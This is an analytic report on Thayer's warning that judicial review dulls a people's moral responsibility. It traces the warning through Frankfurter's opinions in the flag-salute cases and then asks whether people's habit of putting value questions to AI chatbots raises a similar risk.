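# Thayer's Warning that Judicial Review Weakens Popular Moral Responsibility, Applied to AI

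## What Thayer claimed and the theory of democracy behind it

James Bradley Thayer (1831–1902) was a Harvard law professor who thought that American courts struck down too many laws. One of his reasons was that, even when the courts are right, a people that can count on judges to undo its bad laws stops looking hard at those laws and at the politicians who pass them, and in time becomes less able to govern itself. His writings influenced a number of American judges, including Felix Frankfurter, who brought the argument to the Supreme Court. The same worry can arise about artificial intelligence, because many people now ask AI systems to settle value questions, meaning questions about what is right, fair or worth pursuing that facts alone do not settle. If Thayer was right about courts, people who make a habit of this might lose something similar. Whether the comparison holds depends on exactly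 what he claimed.

### Judicial review and the clear-mistake rule

Judicial review is the power of a court to refuse effect to a law it finds contrary to the constitution. In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures work under written constitutions that forbid some measures. Courts normally review a law only when someone it affects argues in a lawsuit that the constitution forbids it. If the judges agree, they decide the case as though the law did not exist. If voters then elect a new legislature that passes the law again, the same reading of the constitution will defeat it again. Voters who dislike the result can amend the constitution, which at the national level requires the consent of three-fourths of the states, or wait for the court to change its interpretation. In Thayer's day, by contrast, no English court could set aside an act of Parliament.

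The US Supreme Court first struck down an act of Congress in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that the people had adopted a written constitution to limit the legislature, that an act beyond those limits is not law, and that judges must therefore disregard it, since their job is to say what the law is. In *John Marshall*, his short 1901 biography, Thayer accepted that courts have this power but thought Marshall's argument was too quick. Presidents and legislators also swear to uphold the constitution, and they have to work out for themselves what it requires, often on questions that no lawsuit will raise. Thayer's example was President Andrew Johnson, who vetoed the Reconstruction Acts of 1867 as unconstitutional but considered it his duty to carry them out after Congress overrode him. Thayer asked why a court's position must be any different if a president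 can owe obedience to a law he believes void.

Thayer's answer concerned how judges should use their power, and he gave it in "The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law", an 1893 article written while conservative lawyers were urging the courts to block new economic regulation. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) reprint its central passages in *American Constitutionalism*. Thayer argued that a judge who studies the constitution carefully and concludes that a law violates it may not strike the law down on that ground alone. The judge must also ask whether legislators could reasonably have read the constitution the other way, and may strike the law down only when their mistake is "so clear that it is not open to rational question". This is the clear-mistake rule, which many later writers call the clear-error rule. It rests on the idea that a constitution often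 permits several reasonable readings and leaves the choice among them to the lawmakers.

Thayer took the form of his test from jury trials. In *To Save Democracy from Juristocracy*, Moyn and Stern (2025) use his lecture notes, journals and letters to trace the test to the English law of evidence, which he was researching in London in the summer of 1883. When he first published the test, in an 1884 letter to the magazine *The Nation*, he cited a recent English libel case, *Belt v. Lawes*. One of the appeal judges in that case had said that asking "would we have reached this verdict?" is very different from asking whether reasonable people could have reached it. A judge who asks only the second question will let many verdicts stand that he thinks are wrong, and Thayer wanted judges to treat legislation the same way.

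He applied this rule even to laws he disliked. During the Civil War, Congress had made paper money legal tender, so creditors had to accept it as payment. Thayer thought this was bad policy but still held that the Supreme Court was right to uphold it. But the rule was vague. When Thayer urged Justice Horace Gray in 1884 to strike down laws only where their invalidity was clear beyond a reasonable doubt, Gray immediately asked what a reasonable doubt was, and Thayer failed to persuade him.

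### The two statements of the warning

The 1893 article contains a version of the warning that is mostly about legislators. Thayer wrote that judicial review tended to "drive out questions of justice and right" and to fill lawmakers' minds with "thoughts of mere legality". He added that they felt little responsibility even about legality: "if we are wrong, they say, the courts will correct it." Tushnet took up this passage a century later in *Policy distortion and democratic debilitation*.

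A legislature considering a bill that would ruin a few people for the convenience of many could fail in two similar but distinct ways. Its members might consider only the legal question of whether the bill would survive in court, and never reach the moral question of whether it was fair. Or they might ask neither question, because they expect judges to deal with any problem later.

In the 1901 biography, Thayer adds voters to the argument and describes a cycle. The people of the states distrust their legislatures, so they fill their constitutions with prohibitions, which the courts enforce too readily. Legislators get used to being distrusted and begin to deserve it. They leave constitutional questions to the courts and assume that "whatever they can constitutionally do they may do". Voters also grow careless and elect men "whom they would not trust with an important private affair". When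 these men pass bad laws and judges strike them down, the public is grateful to the judges, and the cycle repeats.

People remember the book for a passage a few pages later. When a court strikes down a law, Thayer wrote, the correction "comes from the outside", and the people lose the experience, and the "moral education and stimulus", of fighting the question out in ordinary politics and "correcting their own errors". Turning to the courts easily and often would "dwarf the political capacity of the people" and "deaden its sense of moral responsibility". He proposed that judges leave laws alone wherever they could, so that the blame for a bad law would fall on the legislators who had passed it.

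Moyn and Stern found the same warning in a lecture Thayer gave in 1880, four years before he first stated the clear-mistake rule, so he was not just reacting to one decision that irritated him at the end of his life. The Supreme Court had struck down laws requiring people to swear that they had not supported the Confederacy, and Thayer told his students that such decisions made legislators and voters feel that "no one but the courts has any responsibility". The rule was his attempt to address this worry about the public.

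Thayer's 1901 book offers two examples as evidence. The first is the "Granger Cases" of the 1870s, including *Munn v. Illinois*, in which the Supreme Court let states limit what railroads and grain warehouses could charge. The second is the Legal Tender Cases on paper money. Thayer says that in both, the court's refusal to step in left the country to argue the matter out, and that the vigorous thinking that followed was worth more than the harm the laws did. Even if he is right, these examples show only that debate followed restraint. They don't show that the public grew duller because a court had intervened, which is what the warning asserts.

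The paper-money example is also more complicated than Thayer makes it. The Supreme Court at first refused to let the law apply to debts that predated it, but reversed itself in 1871 after President Grant appointed two new justices. The public quarrel that Thayer admired thus included a judicial veto and a political response to it, which suggests that a court's intervention need not end the argument. His chapter gives only one figure, which measures the court's workload rather than anyone's sense of responsibility. The Supreme Court's reports had filled more than five times as many volumes since Marshall's tenure as during it, in less than twice the time.

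In the 1880 lecture he used England as his evidence instead. He said that Parliament was legally free to pass outrageous statutes, but that political tradition and public opinion kept it from doing so. This at least compares a country that has judicial review with one that doesn't. But the two countries differed in many ways besides their courts, and Thayer, who admired England, was lenient in judging what counted as outrageous there.

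### Displacement, distortion and debilitation

Critics of judicial review often treat several complaints as one. Tushnet distinguished three of them in 1995, and the distinction matters for the rest of this report.

The familiar complaint about judicial review is that a handful of judges can override what a recent majority decided, which seems undemocratic. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel called this the "countermajoritarian difficulty". Most American writing on the subject has tried to solve it, usually by defining an area where judges may override majorities without violating democratic principle.

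Tushnet uses the term "policy distortion" for lawmakers choosing the policy that is easiest to defend in court over the one they think best. He drew on a study of France by the political scientist Alec Stone, who found that legislators gave up parts of their own programmes so that the Constitutional Council would not strike down their bills. The prospect of being overruled by a court can therefore change a law even if the court never strikes anything down.

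Democratic debilitation, the last of the three, means that lawmakers and citizens stop considering constitutional questions because the courts will do it. Tushnet points out that distortion and debilitation are opposite problems. Legislators who distort their policies take the judges' view of the constitution too seriously, while debilitated legislators don't take their own view seriously enough. Yet both problems can occur in the same legislature, or even the same person. Tushnet imagines a lawmaker who ignores the constitution when voting on welfare but worries about every word from the Supreme Court when voting on pornography.

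Debilitation is the complaint that matters most for moral responsibility, because it could be true even if every judgment were correct. Suppose a court struck down only laws that violated the constitution and upheld only laws that did not. Displacement would then be a weak complaint, since the majority would lose only what the people had already agreed to give up. Distortion might persist, because nervous legislators could still avoid laws that the court would have allowed. Debilitation would be as bad as before and quite possibly worse, because it is more sensible to leave the thinking to a court when the court is more reliable.

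Thayer seems to have meant the claim in this strong form. He wrote that striking down a law brings a serious evil "even when unavoidable", that is, even when the judges have no proper alternative. Showing that courts decide well therefore does not refute him. A defender of the courts has to show that the public suffers no such loss, that the loss is small, or that something else outweighs it.

Thayer argued, in the 1893 passages that Gillman and colleagues reprint, that courts guard against only a small part of the harm that laws can do. A people would therefore need its own political judgment even if its courts never erred. Courts decide whether a law is constitutional, not whether it is wise, decent or kind, and constitutions leave open a "great range of possible harm and evil". Thayer wrote that "our chief protection lies elsewhere" than in the courts, and against most of that harm a people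 has only its own judgment and that of its representatives.

The reply works only if the habits are connected. Thayer assumed that legislators who stop thinking about constitutional limits will also grow careless about honesty and fair dealing, and that voters will grow careless about whom they elect. He gave no argument for this. A public that leaves constitutional law to specialists might instead have more attention for everything else.

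Tushnet concluded only that distortion and debilitation "may be serious enough" to support Thayer's sense that vigorous judicial review causes trouble for a democracy. He also examined a clause in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms that lets legislatures pass certain laws notwithstanding the Charter. Some Americans had hoped this clause would cure debilitation, but he found that it had not worked that way.

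### Educative democracy

Thayer's confidence that people learn by fighting questions out rests on an idea that Moyn and Stern call educative democracy, the view that a people learns to govern itself by making decisions, making mistakes and correcting them. They trace the idea to a circle of British and American liberals in the decades after 1860, when both countries were extending the vote to far more men than before. When opponents said that the new voters were not fit for power, the liberals answered that people become fit for power by having it.

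John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher from whom the others took much of this, told Parliament in 1867 that the vote would give those who had been excluded, including women, a "stimulus to their faculties". James Russell Lowell, a Harvard professor and poet, said more bluntly that the only way to make men fit for freedom is to make them free. Albert Venn Dicey, the leading English authority on constitutional law and a friend of Thayer's, wrote as a young man that a people gains more from the experience of liberty than it loses through its mistakes.

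Dicey's sentence is the most useful of these because it weighs what people learn from mistakes against the damage the mistakes do. The circle thought that over the long run the lessons are worth more than the damage, though nobody in it thought that majorities were usually right. For the lessons to be learned, a bad law's effects have to become visible, and people have to connect them with the law and with the legislators who voted for it. People must also have the means to reverse the law. If a court strikes the law down before it takes effect, nobody lives under it, so nobody finds out what was wrong with it. That is why Thayer cared so much about who got the blame, and why he could want a law upheld even though he thought it foolish.

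Thayer seems to have believed that the decision belonged to the voters, even when he would have opposed their choice. He was no socialist, but a student's notes from 1895 record him saying that the courts would have to uphold almost every act of the legislature even "if the country rushes into socialism". These notes are Moyn and Stern's best evidence against Tushnet's 1993 essay, which reads Thayer as a conservative who shared the aims of his laissez-faire contemporaries and merely doubted that judges were strong enough to achieve them.

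Others in the circle were less willing to trust voters. Mill had wanted extra votes for the well educated from the beginning. E. L. Godkin, who edited *The Nation*, had promoted the educative view for years, but he called for judges to intervene once letting voters learn from experience threatened private property. Thayer's 1884 letter was partly a reply to him. English conservatives envied the Americans their Supreme Court because it could restrain a mass electorate. Lord Salisbury, who later became prime minister, called it a "magnificent institution".

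Dicey's sum also leaves out who suffers while a majority learns from its mistakes, a question that Thayer never faced directly. In an 1880 lecture on railway law, he called the exclusion of Black passengers from ordinary carriages a "wretched prejudice" and hoped that legislation would help to end it. But he thought that a court could hardly call the practice unreasonable while most travellers wanted it. The lecture concerned the ordinary law of carriers, not the striking down of statutes, though his instinct about who should act was the same. A white majority might well learn from its error in time, but until then Black passengers would remain excluded, and in much of the South they were losing the vote with which they might have brought change sooner. Moyn and Stern found no record of what Thayer thought about that. The episode does not refute the educative view, since the Supreme Court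 had itself struck down a federal act against racial discrimination in 1883, one that an elected Congress had passed. But it does mean that the people who suffer from an error may not be the ones who made it.

### State laws and the historical record

Thayer was inconsistent about which laws his rule protected. According to Moyn and Stern, by 1893 he was limiting it to cases in which a court reviews laws made at its own level of government, as when the Supreme Court reviews an act of Congress. He was readier to let federal courts strike down state laws, though he wavered. Yet in 1901, one of his two examples of the benefits of restraint was *Munn v. Illinois*, in which a federal court reviewed a state law. The inconsistency weakens his rule more than his warning, because if the people of Illinois learn by correcting their own mistakes, they lose the lesson whether a state or a federal court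 intervenes.

Critics have attacked Thayer's history more heavily. In 1893 he presented the clear-mistake rule as settled American practice that he was only restating. Calabresi (2019), in *Originalism and James Bradley Thayer*, disputes his account of judicial review from 1790 onwards and argues that nobody can consistently follow both Thayer and the original understanding of the Constitution. Moyn and Stern think that he presented an English import as American.

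Thayer gave thin evidence for the rule, quoting about a dozen state decisions and five from the Supreme Court in some six pages. For *The Lost History of Judicial Restraint*, Webb (2024) read more than forty nineteenth-century treatises and other legal reference works, along with hundreds of state supreme court decisions from 1780 to 1900, and found much more support for the rule than Thayer had offered. By Thayer's time, judges and treatise writers widely agreed that courts should presume a law valid and strike it down only for a clear violation, and many added that the violation must be beyond reasonable doubt.

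Webb's evidence makes it hard to argue that Thayer invented the rule, even if an English libel case sharpened his wording of it. But Webb adds that judges who accepted the rule did not always follow it. A court can recite a presumption in favour of the legislature and still strike down the statute. Moyn and Stern go further and do not regard self-restraint by judges as a restraint at all.

None of this decides whether the warning is true, because the warning is a claim about how courts affect voters' habits. Judges who ignored the rule could have harmed the public or left it no worse off, whether the rule is as old as the republic or Thayer made up every precedent for it.

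### What the warning needs in order to be true

Thayer wrote as if a single decline were under way, but his sentences describe several processes, and each could occur without the rest.

- Relaxed care: people take less trouble over a decision because they expect someone else to catch the mistake. This is the legislator who says that the courts will correct it.
- Unreasoned acceptance: people adopt the verdict of the court without weighing its reasons. Thayer's voters are simply glad that wiser gentlemen have dealt with the matter.
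- Lost practice: people who seldom decide hard questions and repair their own errors become worse at doing so. Here belong the "political experience" and the dwarfed capacity of 1901.
- Borrowed terms with shared errors: people take from the court the very terms in which they think, as when "is it legal?" replaces "is it just?", and if the court is mistaken, everyone who relies on it is mistaken in the same way. Thayer saw the narrowing of terms. The point about shared error is an extension of his argument.

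Lost practice would do more harm than relaxed care because it would take longer to reverse. A careless legislator may still know how to be careful, so care could return as soon as the court stopped rescuing people. If people had lost practice, Thayer's remedy might leave hard decisions to a public no longer able to make them. He expected that judges who held back would bring the people to "a sense of their own responsibility", but people can feel responsible for a decision before they have the skill to make it.

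## Frankfurter and the flag-salute cases

Thayer had illustrated his warning with disputes over railroad rates and paper money. Forty years later, in 1940, it influenced a Supreme Court decision about two children expelled from school for refusing to salute the flag. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Court, upheld the expulsions, partly on the ground that a people should learn tolerance through argument rather than receive it from judges. The Court overruled the decision in 1943.

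### Minersville School District v. Gobitis

In the autumn of 1935 Lillian Gobitas, aged twelve, and her brother William, aged ten, stopped saluting the flag at their public school in Minersville, a Pennsylvania coal town. They were Jehovah's Witnesses, a small religious group that believed the biblical ban on bowing to graven images applied to flags. According to *The Flag Salute Cases* (Bowman, 2017), neither the school board nor the state had ever made the salute compulsory. At its November meeting the board adopted a rule that treated refusal as insubordination, and the superintendent immediately expelled the children. Their father, a grocer, sent them to a makeshift school in a farmhouse thirty miles away, where the pupils slept three to a bed during the week. He sued, and two lower courts sided with him. Lawyers know the case as *Gobitis* because a clerk misspelled the family's name.

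On 3 June 1940, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed those rulings by eight votes to one. Frankfurter's opinion for the Court did not defend the compulsory salute as good policy, and it conceded that excusing the least popular sects might be wiser. But he thought that legislatures and school boards should decide how to teach loyalty, and that judges who overruled them would become "the school board for the country". He also thought the public would gain if judges held back, because freedom is safest when it is part of a people's habits, and "education in the abandonment of foolish legislation is itself a training in liberty." He therefore wanted opponents of the salute to make their case in "the forum of public opinion" and before the legislatures. This is Thayer's argument, although Frankfurter did not cite him.

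Frankfurter believed judges should hold back only while the ordinary means of changing a law stayed open, so he accepted that courts must protect the right to speak, publish and assemble. He thought Minersville met this condition because the parents could still teach their children what they liked and campaign against the rule.

A week before the decision, Frankfurter wrote privately to Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, who was about to dissent. In the letter, which Bowman reprints, he called it "foolish and perhaps worse" for the school to believe that excusing a few children would go far towards disrupting the exercise. He wanted to use the opinion for "preaching the true democratic faith of not relying on the Court" to produce a tolerant democracy. Teaching the public this lesson was therefore one of his purposes in writing the opinion, and he was prepared to uphold a rule he disliked to do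 so.

Stone thought Frankfurter's condition offered the Witnesses nothing. They could speak, publish and vote but would still lose, because they were few and most people had little patience with their beliefs. He wrote that governments had usually aimed such measures at "politically helpless minorities", and that leaving these groups to the popular will meant giving up the protection the Constitution promised them.

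### The public response, 1940 to 1942

That summer mobs attacked Witnesses in many parts of the country. In Kennebunk, Maine, they burned the group's meeting hall, and in Wyoming they dragged people from their homes at night and made them salute. Bowman cites a sociologist's count of around 1,500 mob attacks between the late 1930s and the early 1950s, most of them soon after the ruling. When a reporter asked a southern sheriff why he was letting a crowd drive Witnesses out of town, the sheriff replied that they were traitors and "the Supreme Court says so".

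The Court had said nothing of the kind. It is hard to know how much of the violence the decision caused, since the attackers seldom mentioned it. Two days before the ruling, the authorities in Odessa, Texas, had arrested sixty Witnesses, and the sheriff beat some of them as supposed Nazi spies. The fall of France had set off a panic about traitors at home, and the Witnesses had made enemies by denouncing other religions on street corners. Stone himself believed that the attacks would have happened anyway.

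The decision's effect on schools is easier to trace. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943) describes how West Virginia responded. The legislature ordered all schools to teach "Americanism", and in January 1942 the state board of education made the salute compulsory, in a resolution whose preamble came largely from Frankfurter's opinion. Parents' and teachers' groups, the Scouts, the Red Cross and the women's clubs complained that the gesture looked too much like Hitler's, and the board seems to have altered it for them. The Witnesses offered to recite their own pledge to respect the flag and obey all laws consistent with God's, but the board made no concession to them. Schools expelled their children, prosecutors charged parents for the children's unlawful absence, and officials threatened to send the children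 to reformatories.

This is awkward for the educative view. Thayer expected that officials whom the courts left alone would start to think for themselves. West Virginia's board instead copied out Frankfurter's opinion and offered it as the case for the salute, though he had expressly declined to say whether the salute was wise. Frankfurter was partly to blame. People easily mistake a judge's refusal to strike down a law for approval of it, and he encouraged this by praising the flag at length and calling national unity an interest "inferior to none in the hierarchy of legal values".

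Elsewhere the ruling provoked the kind of argument Frankfurter had hoped for. The *Washington Post* praised it at first but eventually called for the Court to overturn it. The *New Republic*, which he had once written for, said the Court was dangerously close to falling victim to war hysteria. Several law reviews attacked his reasoning.

Members of the Roosevelt administration also spoke out for the Witnesses, though the government took no formal part in either flag case. The legal scholar Tsai collects their statements in *Reconsidering Gobitis*. In June 1940 Eleanor Roosevelt condemned the Wyoming attack in her newspaper column. Francis Biddle, then Solicitor General, told a national radio audience that "we shall not defeat the Nazi evil by emulating its methods". By April 1942 Biddle was Attorney General, and his department was telling federal prosecutors in a memorandum to press local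 officials to respect the Witnesses' religious freedom and to prosecute only the worst cases. The department also reported in the memorandum that several towns had repealed unconstitutional ordinances after such conversations.

In June 1942 Congress passed a resolution on flag etiquette stating that civilians show full respect during the pledge by simply standing at attention, which the Witnesses had always been willing to do. But the resolution carried no penalties and did not override state rules, and Tsai doubts that Congress meant it as a rejection of *Gobitis*.

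### West Virginia v. Barnette

Two weeks before that resolution, Justices Hugo Black, William Douglas and Frank Murphy, who had all voted with Frankfurter in 1940, said in a dissent in another Witness case that they now thought *Gobitis* was wrong. The Witnesses' lawyer looked for a case that could overturn it and found Gathie and Marie Barnett, aged nine and eight, whose West Virginia school kept sending them home for refusing to salute. News reports at the time said that the presiding judge in the lower court suggested an exemption for religious objectors and that the board refused. Lower courts very rarely decline to follow a recent Supreme Court decision, but his court declined to follow *Gobitis*, and the girls went back to school. On 14 June 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his court's decision by six votes to three.

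Jackson, writing for the majority, answered Frankfurter's 1940 arguments one at a time. Frankfurter had appealed to public opinion, and Jackson replied that a Bill of Rights exists to take some questions out of politics and leave them to the courts. Freedom of speech and worship, he wrote, "may not be submitted to vote". He answered Frankfurter's point that judges know little about schools by saying that they act because their office requires it, whatever their expertise. He also widened the right beyond the religious conscience Stone had defended in 1940, holding that a state may not make anyone profess a political belief, whatever their reason for refusing.

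Two of Jackson's remarks bear more directly on Thayer's argument. Thayer had assumed that if courts stood aside, people would blame the officials who made a bad law. Jackson observed that small local bodies "may feel less sense of responsibility to the Constitution", since the press watches them less closely. The Minersville case supports his point. The town was about nine-tenths Catholic, the Witnesses called the Catholic Church a racket, and the school board had little to fear from its own voters for expelling Witness children. Jackson also wrote that schools that ignore constitutional freedoms teach the young to dismiss the country's principles "as mere platitudes".

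Frankfurter began his dissent by saying that he belonged to "the most vilified and persecuted minority in history" and that he would side with the Court's majority if his own attitudes counted. He thought they did not, because a judge should ask only whether reasonable legislators could have passed such a law. Thirteen justices had considered compulsory salutes before 1943, and every one of them had at some point found nothing unconstitutional in such salutes. Frankfurter reasoned that legislators who agreed with those justices could hardly be unreasonable. His test was Thayer's clear-mistake rule, and near the end he quoted several pages of Thayer's 1901 book, including the passage on moral responsibility.

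Frankfurter then closed with a paragraph of his own, in which he wrote that judges cannot create a liberal spirit by striking down illiberal laws. He argued that a country that constantly debates constitutionality comes "to regard a law as all right if it is constitutional". He considered this habit an enemy of liberalism because so much that should offend a free society is constitutional.

### Authority and effect

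Frankfurter's dissent makes two independent claims. The first is that the Constitution gives judges no power to strike down a law that reasonable people could think valid. The second is that when judges rescue people from bad laws, citizens get worse at protecting freedom themselves.

Frankfurter made two claims, that judges lack the authority to strike down compulsory salutes and that citizens grow lazier when courts enforce the Constitution for them. A reader could accept either and reject the other. If the Constitution plainly forbids compulsory salutes, any resulting laziness would be a harm worth knowing about but no reason for a judge to stay silent, as Thayer himself had allowed. Judges might also lack the authority to intervene even if intervening would only do the public good. Frankfurter wrote as though each claim supported the other. The second certainly makes the first easier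 to accept, since telling a family that its defeat will train the country in liberty is less bleak than telling it that judges have a narrow job.

Jackson answered Frankfurter's claim about authority but said little about the claim that citizens might lose something when a court decides for them. He never denied that second claim, so *Barnette* rejected Frankfurter's conclusion without refuting Thayer's warning.

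### Who corrected the mistake

The three years between the decisions provide a little evidence about Thayer's warning. Frankfurter had predicted that if the Court left the salute alone, the public would debate it and correct the mistake. The public did debate it vigorously, but Bowman mentions no state that dropped its compulsory salute in those years, and West Virginia introduced one. Even Congress was not correcting its own mistake, because it had never required the salute. But three years is a short time, and the country was at war for half of it, so some legislatures might still have dropped the requirement by 1950.

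The critics also directed most of their effort at the Court. In May 1943 the *Washington Post* looked forward to the justices reversing themselves, and the Witnesses put their hopes in lawsuits. A follower of Thayer could say that everyone was waiting for the judges, the habit Thayer warned about. But the Witnesses went to court because they had few votes and many enemies, and had been winning other cases there.

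The overruling of *Gobitis* depended on President Roosevelt's appointments as well as on justices changing their minds. Of the six votes in the *Barnette* majority, one was Stone's, three came from Black, Douglas and Murphy, who had changed their minds, and two came from Jackson and Wiley Rutledge, whom Roosevelt had appointed since 1940. If the two justices who had left the Court had stayed and kept to their views, *Gobitis* would have survived by five votes to four. If Black, Douglas and Murphy had not changed their minds, the vote to keep it would have been six to three.

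Tsai argues that the administration did much to produce both shifts. He considers the usual explanations (new precedents, early private doubts, the course of the war, sympathy for the victims, new appointments) and finds none sufficient alone. In his account, Roosevelt's "Four Freedoms" speech of January 1941, which put freedom of speech and of worship first among the country's aims, made Frankfurter's opinion look out of step with the war against Nazism. Roosevelt then made Stone Chief Justice and appointed Jackson, who as Attorney General had complained bitterly to colleagues about *Gobitis*, and Rutledge, who had criticised it in a public speech within days of the decision.

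The evidence is good for the appointments and for officials such as Biddle. It is weaker for Roosevelt himself, who never commented publicly on the case. Tsai takes this silence as a deliberate rejection of the ruling, but Roosevelt faced an election in November 1940 and had good reason to avoid a quarrel about the flag, whatever he thought of the ruling. Why the three justices changed their minds is also uncertain. Black and Douglas attributed the change to "long reflection". But when Frankfurter asked in 1940 whether Black had spent the summer rereading the Constitution, Douglas replied that Black had been reading the newspapers, which suggests that news coverage may have influenced him.

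Public argument and an elected president changed what the Court was willing to decide, and the Court then imposed the result on school boards that the argument had not persuaded. One part of the public used a court to correct another part, which does not fit well with Thayer's contrast between a people correcting its own errors and being corrected from outside.

Tsai complains that Jackson's opinion borrowed Roosevelt's language without acknowledgement and left out the administration's efforts, so that later generations came to see the judges as lone heroes. If he is right, the story of *Barnette* may have done some of the damage that Thayer feared, since people who think judges rescued the Witnesses unaided have a reason to leave the next such case to judges. But the episode mainly shows what happened while the Court held back. To learn whether the Court's later intervention weakened anyone's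 sense of responsibility, we would have to compare how seriously school boards and voters took the freedom of dissenters before and after 1943.

### Who paid for the lesson

Frankfurter's training in liberty harmed the Gobitas family, among others. The trial judge put the cost of the children's private schooling at $3,200, a large sum for a small grocer during the Depression. A local church organised a boycott of the shop. Neither child returned to the Minersville public schools, and Lillian was about nineteen by the time the Court reversed itself.

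Those who learned something were mostly people outside Minersville, such as newspaper editors, government lawyers and three justices. Most families in the town had no bad experience to learn from, because their children already saluted and the rule did not burden them. When a law harms only a small and unpopular group, most voters will not feel the harm and so will not notice that they made a mistake. In 1940 much of the public heard about the Witnesses' situation because mobs were beating them. If the schools had expelled the children quietly and there had been no mob violence, there might have been far less of the debate that Frankfurter wanted.

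Thayer's examples did not raise this difficulty so sharply. Railroads and creditors lost money under the laws he discussed, but they had lawyers and political influence, and farmers, shippers and borrowers also felt the laws' effects. His advice suits such laws better than the flag salute. Stone had already suggested a way to separate the two kinds of case in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). Courts could defer to legislatures on economic matters and look harder at laws affecting "discrete and insular minorities", where prejudice may stop ordinary politics from working. A judge could adopt that division and still believe Thayer's warning about the laws on which courts would defer.

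Frankfurter held that the Constitution gives judges no greater veto over one kind of liberty than over another, and he doubted that they could decide which consciences deserved protection in a country with more than 250 religious denominations. He argued that striking down a civil law because it offended a minority treated the minority's conscience as more sacred than the majority's. He also pointed out that a court can only strike a law down, while a legislature can write an exemption. Legislatures do have that advantage, but West Virginia's board had received a suggestion to write an exemption and, according to newspaper accounts, rejected it.

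His better defence is that the courts had not reliably protected the Witnesses either. Before *Gobitis*, the Supreme Court had rejected the same claim four times without a full hearing, and in 1940 it did so again at length. For the next three years, the children who stayed out of school bore the harm while the justices, as well as the public, learned from their mistake.

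## How asking an AI resembles and differs from going to court

Americans have fought for decades in legislatures, at the ballot box and in court over whether doctors may help dying patients end their lives. They can now also ask a chatbot. Thayer's warning was about courts, and whether it applies to AI depends on how asking a chatbot differs from filing a lawsuit.

### One question, two routes

In 1991 voters in Washington state rejected a proposal to legalise assisted dying. In January 1994 four doctors, three gravely ill patients and a campaign group sued the state, arguing that its ban violated the federal Constitution. They won before a trial judge, lost before a panel of the appeals court and won before a larger panel of that court. In June 1997 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in *Washington v. Glucksberg*. All three patients had died by then. Chief Justice William Rehnquist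 ended the Court's opinion by saying that the decision "permits this debate to continue". Washington's voters legalised assisted dying in 2008.

In Canada, by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on physician-assisted death in *Carter v. Canada* (2015) as it applied to consenting adults with grievous and irremediable conditions, and gave Parliament a year to write a new law. This is the kind of rescue by the courts that Thayer warned about. Washington's history is close to what he hoped judicial restraint would produce.

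Suppose a state is about to vote on assisted dying and a million of its residents ask a chatbot about it. A nurse wants to know whether the safeguards are adequate, a man whose mother is dying wants to know what is right, and a student wants to know how to vote. Each gets a reply within seconds. Many replies will only set out arguments on both sides, because AI companies train their chatbots to be wary of political questions, but a user who presses may get a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat named Taylor who could not decide whom to support for mayor. She asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for links to respected progressive groups and for strategic voting options, and it recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a rival.

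Courts and chatbots also answer different questions. The justices in 1997 had to decide whether the Constitution forbade the ban, and any of them could have thought the ban cruel and still upheld it. A chatbot user can ask outright whether the ban is wrong, so Thayer's complaint that legality crowds out justice hardly applies to chatbots. But courts left the moral question to the public, and a chatbot user can let the chatbot decide that question too.

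### Binding force and timing

A chatbot's answer binds nobody, and this difference weakens Thayer's worry more than any other. The Canadian court's ruling ended the ban even for Canadians who supported it, but a chatbot's reply changes no law, and the person who asked for it can ignore it. Thayer's legislators had a sensible reason to be careless, since judges would strike down some of their mistakes. A legislator who votes for a badly drafted assisted-dying bill cannot expect a chatbot to annul it. If a million people vote on bad advice, they or other voters will have to correct the mistake, because no correction will come "from the outside", as it did in Thayer's account of judicial review.

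However, a court's judgment doesn't bind anyone's opinions either. Canadians who disagreed with their Supreme Court were free to keep disagreeing. Thayer feared that people in their position would stop thinking about the matter, and people can do that after receiving advice as well as after a judgment. Experiments could test whether AI users do.

A court normally rules after the public or its representatives have decided something. Washington's voters had argued about assisted dying and voted on it before anyone sued. A chatbot's answer tends to come earlier, while the person asking is still making up their mind, so some users may never form a view of their own for anyone to correct. That strengthens the worry about the habit of judging, but the habit of correcting errors is safer, because a chatbot's answer does not stop a law from taking effect. A state that adopts a bad assisted-dying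 law after a million chatbot conversations will still live under the law, see its effects and be able to repeal it. Thayer's circle thought that people learned most from this experience.

### "Common and easy resort"

Asking an AI is easier than going to court, which makes Thayer's worry considerably stronger when applied to AI. He blamed the decline he described on a "common and easy resort" to the courts, a phrase that fits AI better because going to court was never very easy. The Washington case took almost three and a half years and required lawyers, money and plaintiffs whom the law affected. The US Supreme Court now hears about sixty cases a year, and most citizens will never bring a constitutional claim in any court. Anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot about assisted dying at any hour, usually for free, and then ask about taxes or immigration.

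In one small respect, though, asking an AI requires more of people than relying on the courts did. Thayer's voters could leave matters to the courts without doing anything, because other people brought the lawsuits, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a law is just has at least noticed that there is a question.

Very many people could form the habit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that its Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The two figures can't be added together, because one counts weekly users and the other monthly users, and many people use both products.

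Most of this use has nothing to do with value questions. The best measurement of people seeking personal advice is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which took a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automated classifier identified about 6% of these as conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those, 76% were mainly about health, careers, relationships or money. The remaining quarter included parenting, legal problems and personal development as well as ethics and spirituality, so ethics and spirituality together accounted for at most about 1.4% of all the conversations.

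That figure could be too low for present purposes. The researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so a conversation in which a woman asked whether to help her father die might have counted under health. They also included personal questions such as "Should I help my father die?" but excluded requests for general opinions, such as "Should the state permit assisted dying?", although Thayer would have cared more about the general question.

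*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pooled three collections containing roughly four million conversations and classed 3.9% of them as political. The share was 3.3% in the largest collection and 18.7% in one made up of conversations that users had chosen to share by link, so the estimate depends heavily on whose chats researchers can see. About nine in ten of the users' political messages were classed as practical and about one in ten as expressive, but these categories don't identify which users wanted to know what they ought to think.

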